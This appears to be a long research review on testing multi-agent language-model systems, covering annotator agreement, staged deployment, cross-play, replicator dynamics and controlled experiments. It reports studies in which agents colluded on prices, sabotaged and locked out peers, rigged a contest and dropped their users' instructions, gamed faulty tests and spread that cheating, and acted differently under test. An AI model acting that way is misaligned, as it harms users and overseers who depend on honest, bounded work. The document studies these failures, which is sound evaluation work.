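*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used checklist, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It groups 14 failure modes into three families: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. For example, an agent may repeat a step it has already finished, withhold information that another agent needs, or end the task too early.

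A checklist is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. The usual measure of this is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each mark 90% of traces as fine. They would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

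Three people using the MAST checklist reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces, which they labelled after refining the definitions. Agreement was 0.79 on systems that weren't used to develop the checklist, which is probably a better guide to how it works for new users. The traces came from older models such as GPT-4o, so the categories are likely to stay useful longer than any count of how often each failure occurs.

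Agreement in other studies has often been lower. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures, and all three chose exactly the same set of categories for 52% of them (kappa 0.57). They agreed least on whether a group was repeating itself or had stalled (0.37). In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators agreed more on which agent had caused a failure (0.72 on a similar measure) than on the step where it began (0.64). Agreement among four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) was only 0.40 on whether agents had properly established the facts they told each other. Claims about exactly where a group went wrong therefore deserve more caution than claims that it failed.

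Nobody can read thousands of long traces, so testers increasingly use a model as the judge. Cemri and colleagues found that their model judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.77, close to the agreement between people on new systems. But model judges can miss many failures. In *MASIF* (2026), a model labelled 1,828 traces, and two people then checked 45 of them. They found 21 failures that the model had missed, in 11 of the traces. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so the two checkers had probably missed some as well.

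A judge's errors matter most when they lean in one direction. Fadel and colleagues used a model to score opinions on a seven-point scale. Its scores matched a human reader's exactly on 62% of texts and were within one point on 93%. When the two differed, the model usually rated the text as more extreme. This could distort a claim about how extreme the groups became, but it affects a comparison between groups and separated agents less, because the same model scored both.

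The judge should also take no part in the test. *TerraLingua* uses a model called the AI Anthropologist, which reads the logs afterwards, tags events such as cooperation or theft, and checks its tags against the raw log. Nothing it writes goes back to the agents. If it did, the agents could adapt to how it judges, and the scores would partly reflect that. Fadel and colleagues did use their scoring model during the discussion in two of their methods for preserving disagreement, so, as they acknowledge, the measured gains are not independent of the scorer.

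### From simulation to limited release

A well-controlled test can still be a poor guide to real use. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) treat this as a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results, and matches what happens in the world. They doubt that any single method can establish validity for language models, and recommend combining several kinds of evidence and testing in stages, each allowing a little more exposure to possible harm.

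A tester of an office market might start with invented goods and play money, then move to the real chat system with a person approving every deal. A limited release might then look much like Project Deal. Before each stage, the tester should write down what they expect to happen and which results would stop the trial. If the release goes differently from the simulation, the tester learns that the simulation was wrong while the losses are still small. Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that control all the agents involved. Staging is harder when some agents belong to other companies, because no single tester can limit what those agents are exposed to.

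Researchers can also check a simulation's realism by comparing it with real records. The forum study compared its 30 simulated months with 30 matching periods from Voat, a real discussion site, on activity, toxicity and who replied to whom. This check requires data from a similar human or AI group. A simulated world like *TerraLingua*'s has no such counterpart, so it is better suited to studying mechanisms, such as the effects of shared notes, than to predicting how often something will happen in an office.

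Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Invented company names, oddly convenient temptations and email accounts with no history can reveal a test. In a group, a single message from one agent saying that the scenario looks artificial could change how the whole group behaves in that run, which is another reason to count runs rather than agents.

Testers can search the traces for such remarks and compare the runs that contain them with those that don't. This comparison is only suggestive, because the runs may differ in other ways and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A stronger check is to randomly assign runs to a more or a less realistic version of the same scenario and compare the results. In a limited release the work is real, so a model sees fewer signs of a test. If the agents behave worse there than in simulation,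 they may have recognised the simulation as a test, or real users may have asked for things the tester didn't anticipate.

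## How can a few tests stand for the many possible mixtures of models?

Nobody can test every mixture of models, so testers try a few and draw conclusions about the rest. They can test one model with a fixed set of partners, pair every model with every other, or use the results of those pairings to work out which models are likely to become common. Each method relies on assumptions about the mixtures it leaves out.

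### Counting the mixtures

Suppose ten models are available and they work in groups of four, with repeats allowed. If roles don't matter, the number of mixtures is

13! / (4! × 9!) = 715

If each of the four agents has a different role, such as planner, coder, reviewer and tester, there are ten choices of model for each role, or 10⁴ = 10,000 mixtures. With three versions of every model, the number of mixtures rises from 715 to 40,920 without distinct roles, and from 10,000 to 810,000 with them. A choice between two sets of instructions for each agent multiplies the larger figure by 16, to about 13 million. Even testing only the original 715 mixtures, 20 times each, would take 14,300 runs.

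A tester who only wants the average failure rate can draw mixtures at random. About 300 runs without a failure would put that average below 1%. But if all 715 mixtures are equally likely, each has only about a one in three chance of being drawn in 300 runs, so the tester could easily miss a single dangerous mixture. The tester would also have to know how common each mixture will be in real use, which is usually unclear before release.

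### Testing one model among unfamiliar partners

One way to reduce the number of tests is to test every model against the same few background populations. With five populations, ten models need 50 tests, and an eleventh model adds five more.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a well-known version of this test called Melting Pot. Their paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The fraction may also change from day to day. Melting Pot therefore tests a focal population in "visitor" mode, where unfamiliar agents outnumber it, and in "resident" mode, where it outnumbers them. A third mode uses only copies of one agent, to see what happens if everyone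 behaves as that agent does.

The focal agents could practise in each game but never met the background agents before the test. These agents were small neural networks that learned simple video games by trial and error, not language models. The first release had about 85 scenarios in 21 games. In two games, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well as selfish ones among familiar partners, but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. They had only learned to cooperate, so others could exploit them. In a chemistry game, one type of agent did well with its usual partners but badly with its own copies, because some agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

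*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, and allowed players to have different roles. A public *Melting Pot Contest* followed in 2023. The 2024 contest moved to language models and used Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe their actions in ordinary text and another model, the game master, decides what happens.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the contest, which drew 197 participants and final agents from 25 teams. Every agent had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compared the software around the model rather than different models. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages,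 and played games on a reality show. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their designs to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than current models, so the low average is poor evidence of what models can do now.

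The contest's last stage is more useful for judging the method. The top five agents and the baseline played each other, and the best agent among the earlier partners was not the best among these. The agent that had ranked fourth won, and the previous leader came last of the six on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. Three other ranking methods also put the new winner first, but put the previous leader fourth.

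*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a card game. Twenty trained agents played a tournament against each other, and their ranks had almost no relation to how often they beat two language models (a rank correlation of −0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The three agents that beat the language models most often had finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the tournament, although all 20 won at least 82% of their games against the language models.

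A background population can be unfamiliar and varied yet nothing like the partners an agent will meet. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, and they limited their own tests of this kind to bots that were trained on human games or follow human players' conventions. For commercial agents, the equivalent would be a population built from the models and instructions that companies actually use.

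### Pairing every model with every other

A tester can pair every model with every other, which researchers call cross-play, instead of choosing a background population. Ten models make 55 pairings, including ten in which a model is paired with a copy of itself (self-play). Each entry in the resulting payoff table is the average payoff to the row's model when it is paired with the column's model. If the two sides have different roles, such as buyer and seller, ten models make 100 pairings.

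Chirra and colleagues show why self-play is not enough. In *Overcooked V2*, two cooks work in the same kitchen and receive a shared score. On one layout, pairs trained together with a standard method scored 145. When the researchers paired cooks from separate runs of the same method, the score fell to −81, because the cooks in each run had learned their own arbitrary conventions.

They then gave language models two hours to write a program that would play well with an unknown partner. On the same layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 161 with their own copies and 155 with programs from separate runs of Astra. For Claude Fable 5.1, the scores were 174 and 172. Programs by models from different companies also worked together, and the Astra and Fable pairing did best. But even programs by the same model weren't always compatible. On another layout, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with their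 own copies and 120 with programs from separate runs. Compatibility also depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked for the highest score with an identical copy, more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A payoff table therefore applies to a model with particular instructions.

Testers could run fewer tests if they could estimate the results of mixed pairings from self-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) offers some preliminary support from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. But Hanabi players all share one score, and when players' interests conflict, the payoffs in a mixed pair can lie well outside the range of the two self-play scores.

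Results from pairs also don't always determine what happens in larger groups. Suppose that each of four agents has 1 to keep or contribute to preventing a disaster, and everyone gets a bonus of 2 if at least two agents contribute. An agent that keeps its money earns 1, 1, 3 or 3 when zero, one, two or three of the others contribute. If results from pairs added up, each extra contributor would raise its payoff by the same amount. A tester who suspects a threshold like this has to test some full groups.

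### Which models would spread?

A payoff table can also suggest which mixtures deserve attention, by showing what would happen if users kept switching to whatever scored best. Take two models with these payoffs, shown for the row's model:

| | Meets A | Meets B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | 3 | 0 |
| B earns | 5 | 1 |

A looks better in self-play, where it earns 3 and B earns 1. Now let x be A's share of a population in which agents meet at random. The average payoffs are

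A: 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x

B: 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x

B is ahead by 1 + x, which is positive whatever the mixture.

| A's share | A earns | B earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

Each user gains by switching from A to B, but every switch lowers the population average. Eventually everyone uses B and earns 1, although they could all have earned 3 with A.

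The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this process for any number of models:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of users with model i, fᵢ is that model's average payoff in the current population, and f̄ is the average over all users. A model spreads when it earns more than the average. With only A and B, the equation becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(3x − (1 + 4x)) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

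This is negative for any mixture of the two, so A always declines. Time in the equation has no fixed unit, so the equation shows which way the population moves but not how many months that would take.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, applied this method to six model configurations in four games that set individual gain against the common good. They argue that a model in such games can only be scored relative to a population. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, an equal mixture of the six averaged 0.07. After 1,000 steps of the replicator equation, the average fell to 0.02. GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time in most of the games, was driven out much as A was.

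When the rules let the models agree on binding payments to each other, the average rose instead, from 0.80 to almost 1.00. The models' rankings also changed. In one game with these payment contracts, a small Qwen model was second-best in the equal mixture but second-worst in the final one. Tewolde and colleagues ran each match-up only three times, so the totals are more reliable than any single entry in their tables.

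An error in a single entry in the table can change the forecast. One way to check whether the forecast is robust to such errors is to resample the recorded games many times, rebuild the table each time, and see whether the population still moves in the same direction. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) did this with 2,000 resampled tables.

### Hundreds of agents

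We can learn little about groups of 64 or 256 from a payoff table for pairs, and calling a language model for every move in groups that large is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this expense by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code, which could play any number of games without calling the model again.

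Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In each round a player either cooperated or defected, knowing how many others had cooperated before but not which ones. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude and game, making 9,216 in total.

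- **Public goods:** Each player keeps 1 or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all n players, so a player earns 2 × (number of contributors) / n, plus 1 if it contributed nothing.
- **Collective risk:** Every player earns 2 if at least half of the group contributes. Those who don't contribute earn 1 more.
- **Common resource:** Players harvest from a stock S that regrows. A restrained player takes S / 2n and a greedy one takes S / n. If everyone is greedy in the same round, nothing is left to regrow.

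The researchers first checked how each strategy responded to all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated in 39% of these histories, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. The wording of the prompt sometimes had unexpected effects. For all three models in the resource game, strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish set than to those written for the other three Collective words.

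They then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for each composition. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, while results for Claude and GPT collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%. In the resource game, Gemini did well in every group of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only about half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective. A tester who tried only groups of four would have rated Gemini the safest of the three for that game.

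The last experiment simulated 512 users who copied each other. In each generation, every user's agent played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared their payoff with that of a random other user, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a much more successful one up to 73% of the time. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

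| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score means that the large groups almost never averted the disaster. In the collective-risk game, the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%.

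Small groups probably did better partly because of chance. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, and its success gives others a reason to copy it. This almost never happens in a group of 64. The incentive to cooperate is also weaker in larger groups, since a player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show that the models themselves become less cooperative in larger groups.

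The difference between small and large groups held up when users copied success four times more strongly or four times less strongly, and when they played 16 games per generation instead of four. The exact figures varied widely, with welfare in the large public goods groups ranging from 1% to 19%. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not predictions. Their agents had only two actions to choose from and could not talk or build reputations, both of which people often rely on to sustain cooperation.

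### When the forecast breaks down

The payoffs in a payoff table are easy to determine for a game and fairly easy for a market, but harder when a group of agents writes software or handles patients' records. If the table leaves out a harm, such as a privacy breach that the user never hears about, the equation will favour models that save effort in ways that cause it. A tester can record such harms in a separate table, but the harms won't affect which model users choose unless users notice them.

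Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of changing models, and they assume that users can see how well others are doing. But users may not notice their own payoffs, as in Project Deal, and then they have little reason to switch.

A fixed table also assumes that strategies stay the same. Suppose A's developer teaches it to recognise B and stop cooperating with it, so that each earns 1 when they meet. A's average payoff becomes 1 + 2x and B's becomes 1, so A spreads from any starting share above zero. Strategies could also change with the stakes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that multiplying every payoff by the same number changes only the speed of the replicator equation, not where it leads. As the title indicates, though, language models may cooperate more or less when the stakes change, so a table measured with play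 money may not hold for large contracts.

The most routine problem is that models are replaced by new versions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an earlier evolutionary test on four newer models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A general tendency may persist after an update, but the researchers had to rerun the test to find out. Replacing one of ten models puts the results for 10 of the 55 pairings and 220 of the 715 groups of four out of date. Testing the new combinations may require access to a rival's model. The results for the other 45 pairings are still accurate, but the forecast of what will spread is no longer reliable, because a single new model can displace all the others, as B displaced A.

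## What have controlled tests of interacting models found?

In controlled tests, groups of models have agreed to keep prices up, sabotaged each other's work, overlooked facts that only one member knew, and copied each other's cheating. Some newer models did much better on the same tests, and small changes in the instructions often changed the result. Most of these findings therefore apply to the models and setup tested, and the size of an effect in a test is a poor guide to how often the behaviour happens in real use.

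Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the broadest set of experiments. All the agents were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical prompts and separate virtual machines (simulated computers), but shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that each searched an assigned part of the code and had no contact with each other.

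With a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Coordination may not explain all of this more than tenfold difference, because the two searches also differed in other ways. The table adjusts for two of them. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much work it did.

| | Coordinating group | Separate agents | Ratio |
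|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million | 4.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 4.9 | 3.2 | about 1.5 |

The group used about four times as many tokens. It could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the separate agents to look. Counting only the core code, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and because 21 is a small count, chance could explain most of the remaining difference. However, the last row divides by all 27 million tokens, including those the group used outside the core, so it probably understates the group's efficiency there. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure.

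Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, even though it found far more overall. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible would benefit from using both methods.

The test shows that a group of agents can sustain a large search and choose its own targets. The agents built themselves tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. But the test can't show that talking to each other helped, because Anthropic didn't compare them with 45 agents that had the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum.

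Groups of models have looked less impressive when compared with a single agent under matched conditions. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent arrangements with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same tools and cost accounting throughout. Five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 percentage points below the single agent, and the difference for the sixth was too small to show which was better. The tests used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, so the result is better evidence that a fair baseline matters than of what current groups can do.

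### Writing code together

Agents that look for flaws barely depend on each other, because if one misses a flaw, the others can carry on. For a harder test, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Agents submitted changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which become part of the game only once someone merges them.

Agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on newer models merged most of the pull requests they opened.

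A high merge rate can be misleading, though, because agents can avoid conflicts by avoiding each other. Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing, which is how far an agent works on files that others have largely written. In symbols,

code sharing = Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the proportion of file i that the agent wrote. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that wrote half of each file scores 0.5.

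Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates but hardly worked together, since the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to teams and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference.

The test shows that a group can improve on an obvious measure of teamwork by working together less. It doesn't show whether 80 agents did better than one, because it had no solo baseline. Nor does either measure show whether a group made something worth having. The games were bad in every version, running at the wrong speed for people and with interfaces that were hard to understand.

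### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of the game test, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a working copy of the code) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

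The tendency behind repeated titles, which are harmless, can also overload a shared system. In another test, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. Each agent had a reason to keep trying, but together they flooded the queue. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000.

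Anthropic picked these examples, so they don't show how often correlated failures happen, but they do show that such failures can happen without any agent malfunctioning. To find out how much of the problem comes from using copies of one model, someone would have to run the same queue with a mixture of models.

### Setting prices

Copies of one model may also easily settle on the same price. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. The game was a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Every seller paid a wholesale price of 10.

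When the agents had a private channel, they quickly began to collude. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

In theory, an agreement like this is hard to maintain. Suppose that every seller charges $15 and they share 100 buyers equally. With three sellers, each earns about $167 per round, but one that drops its price by a cent attracts all 100 buyers and earns $499. With eight sellers, each earns only $62.50, so the temptation is greater. A seller gains by keeping to the agreement only if there are likely to be enough later rounds in which the others could punish it. If undercutting starts a permanent price war that leaves everyone with no profit, and the game continues after each round with probability δ, keeping to the agreement pays when

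δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where n is the number of sellers. The threshold is 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. Results for each number of sellers would therefore be informative, but Anthropic reports them together.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't establish that, because sellers with equal costs that compete as hard as they can also end up at the same price, just above $10. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above cost the price settled. Anthropic doesn't report this, so readers can't calculate a collusion index.

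The runs with private messages are stronger evidence because the traces contain the agreement. Sellers also aligned their prices in the runs without private messages, so blocking those messages doesn't prevent it. Neither set of runs shows how much buyers would lose, or whether sellers using different companies' models would settle on a price as easily.

### Pooling private facts

A group can also fail because its members don't use what each of them knows. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments or two properties. Suppose all four agents know the same three good things about candidate A, and each also knows a different good thing about candidate B. Each agent prefers A, by three points to one, but if they pool their facts, B wins by four to three. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

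Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

The scores of 17% to 36% should be compared with a chance rate of about 31%, not 50%. The better option needed a majority, or at least three of the four votes, and four agents voting at random would reach that 5/16 of the time. Most of the models therefore did about as well as random voting, or worse.

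Because the single agent did so well, the groups' failures must have come from the discussion, not from an inability to judge the evidence. The scores don't show whether the agents never shared their private facts or shared them and were ignored. A tester could check this by adding a scripted message that lists every private fact. If the groups still chose wrongly, the agents were failing to act on what they had read.

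Trusting other agents more would help with this problem, but it could also make agents easier to mislead. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle notice contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

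Anthropic concludes that no general level of trust can solve both problems, and that agents need something like the reputations and courts that people rely on. That may be right, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests without such institutions, so a better model could tell when to believe another agent, at least in these simple cases.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours and enough access to the shared machine to interfere with each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

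All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and began to sabotage them. Agents undid or blocked each other's work, locked each other out, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one of the agents give up and refuse to take part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
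- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

Sorting runs by how they ended leaves out what happened during them. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. An owner might care about the use of force even if the agents eventually resolved the conflict. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so greater ability doesn't by itself make the conflict safer.

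A truce isn't necessarily what the users wanted either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. This is better than sabotage, but the agents settled a question that a person should probably have answered.

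With 120 runs per model, the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models is too large to be explained by chance. The test shows that ordinary instructions can lead to sabotage when they conflict and the agents have the access to act on them, but it doesn't measure how often users will give conflicting instructions. Every group consisted of three copies of one model, so we also can't infer what would happen if Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 were in the same group. For example, an agent that is quick to offer a truce might do badly against one that isn't.

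### How cheating spreads

A different kind of failure occurs when agents have the same goal and one of them finds a dishonest way to reach it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, fixing the predictions and analysis for each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

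Every agent received a programming task with one wrong test, which a correct solution always failed. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether each had been accepted.

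When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when shown that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown it.

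Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, and agents are likely to cheat on the same problems as each other. Anderson raises a similar doubt about the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents that found their peers' messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

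Vaid's other experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter chose what each agent saw. In one, agents running on gpt-5.6-luna (an OpenAI model) cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in the record and 96% of the time after Vaid added a single accepted one. With gpt-5.6-terra the share rose from 17% to 58%, and with GPT-4.1 it rose from 9% to 86%. Exposure therefore causes a large increase in cheating, though for some models the increase is smaller than the gap between 4% and 94% suggests.

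Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. This suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and that rejecting it removes only the permission.

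Cheating also carried over to new tasks within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, compared with 32% if they had not. In this setup, most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The cheating rates were then 39% and 32%.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

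Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

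On the second problem, no model copied the planted cheater, and all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. These tests show that cheating can spread between neighbours in a network, but this may depend on the problem, and two problems are far too few to estimate how often it happens.

Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in each round. Counting each agent only once lowers the total to at most about 12,400. For the networks, the design effect makes the number of independent observations closer to 12 than to the thousands of submissions. Vaid tested six leading models, but about 80% of the agents were in experiments that used only gpt-5.6-luna. These included all the experiments on networks, AI reviewers and new tasks.

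The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model's resistance may depend on its version and on the kind of cheat, so these results don't support a ranking of companies.

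### Why other ideas spread less easily

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published three months earlier, had more reassuring results. It studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. The researchers had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one an unrelated cause to promote. Two of the causes were mostly benign (whale welfare and AI welfare), and two were harmful (one country's supremacy and AI supremacy). Another model had repeatedly rewritten the promoter's instructions and kept the versions that spread best.

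An agent counted as converted only if its final memory file clearly argued for the cause. Harmful causes spread less well than benign ones. Support for AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the promoter could reach only one agent, which then had to convince the rest, the cause rarely spread. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

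Vaid's cheats were much harder to stop, but the two studies don't contradict each other. A love of whales doesn't help an agent write code, so an agent can ignore it and carry on with its work. In Vaid's experiments, the cheat was the only way to pass, so agents had a reason to copy it that had nothing to do with persuasion.

The source of approval also differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues relied on one agent to persuade the others, whereas in Vaid's experiments the system marked the cheat as accepted. When Vaid instead had the cheater recommend its method in a team chat, about as many agents cheated with the recommendation (53 of 84) as without it (54 of 84). Both studies therefore suggest that agents can resist a peer's encouragement, but Vaid's shows that official approval is much harder for them to resist.

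This may also explain why warnings worked so much better in one study than in the other. In Vaid's experiments, after a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Timing may also matter, since Papadopoulos and colleagues put their warning in the agents' initial instructions. It can't be the whole explanation, because Vaid's initial instructions also prohibited cheating, although they did not warn that a teammate's accepted work might break the rules.

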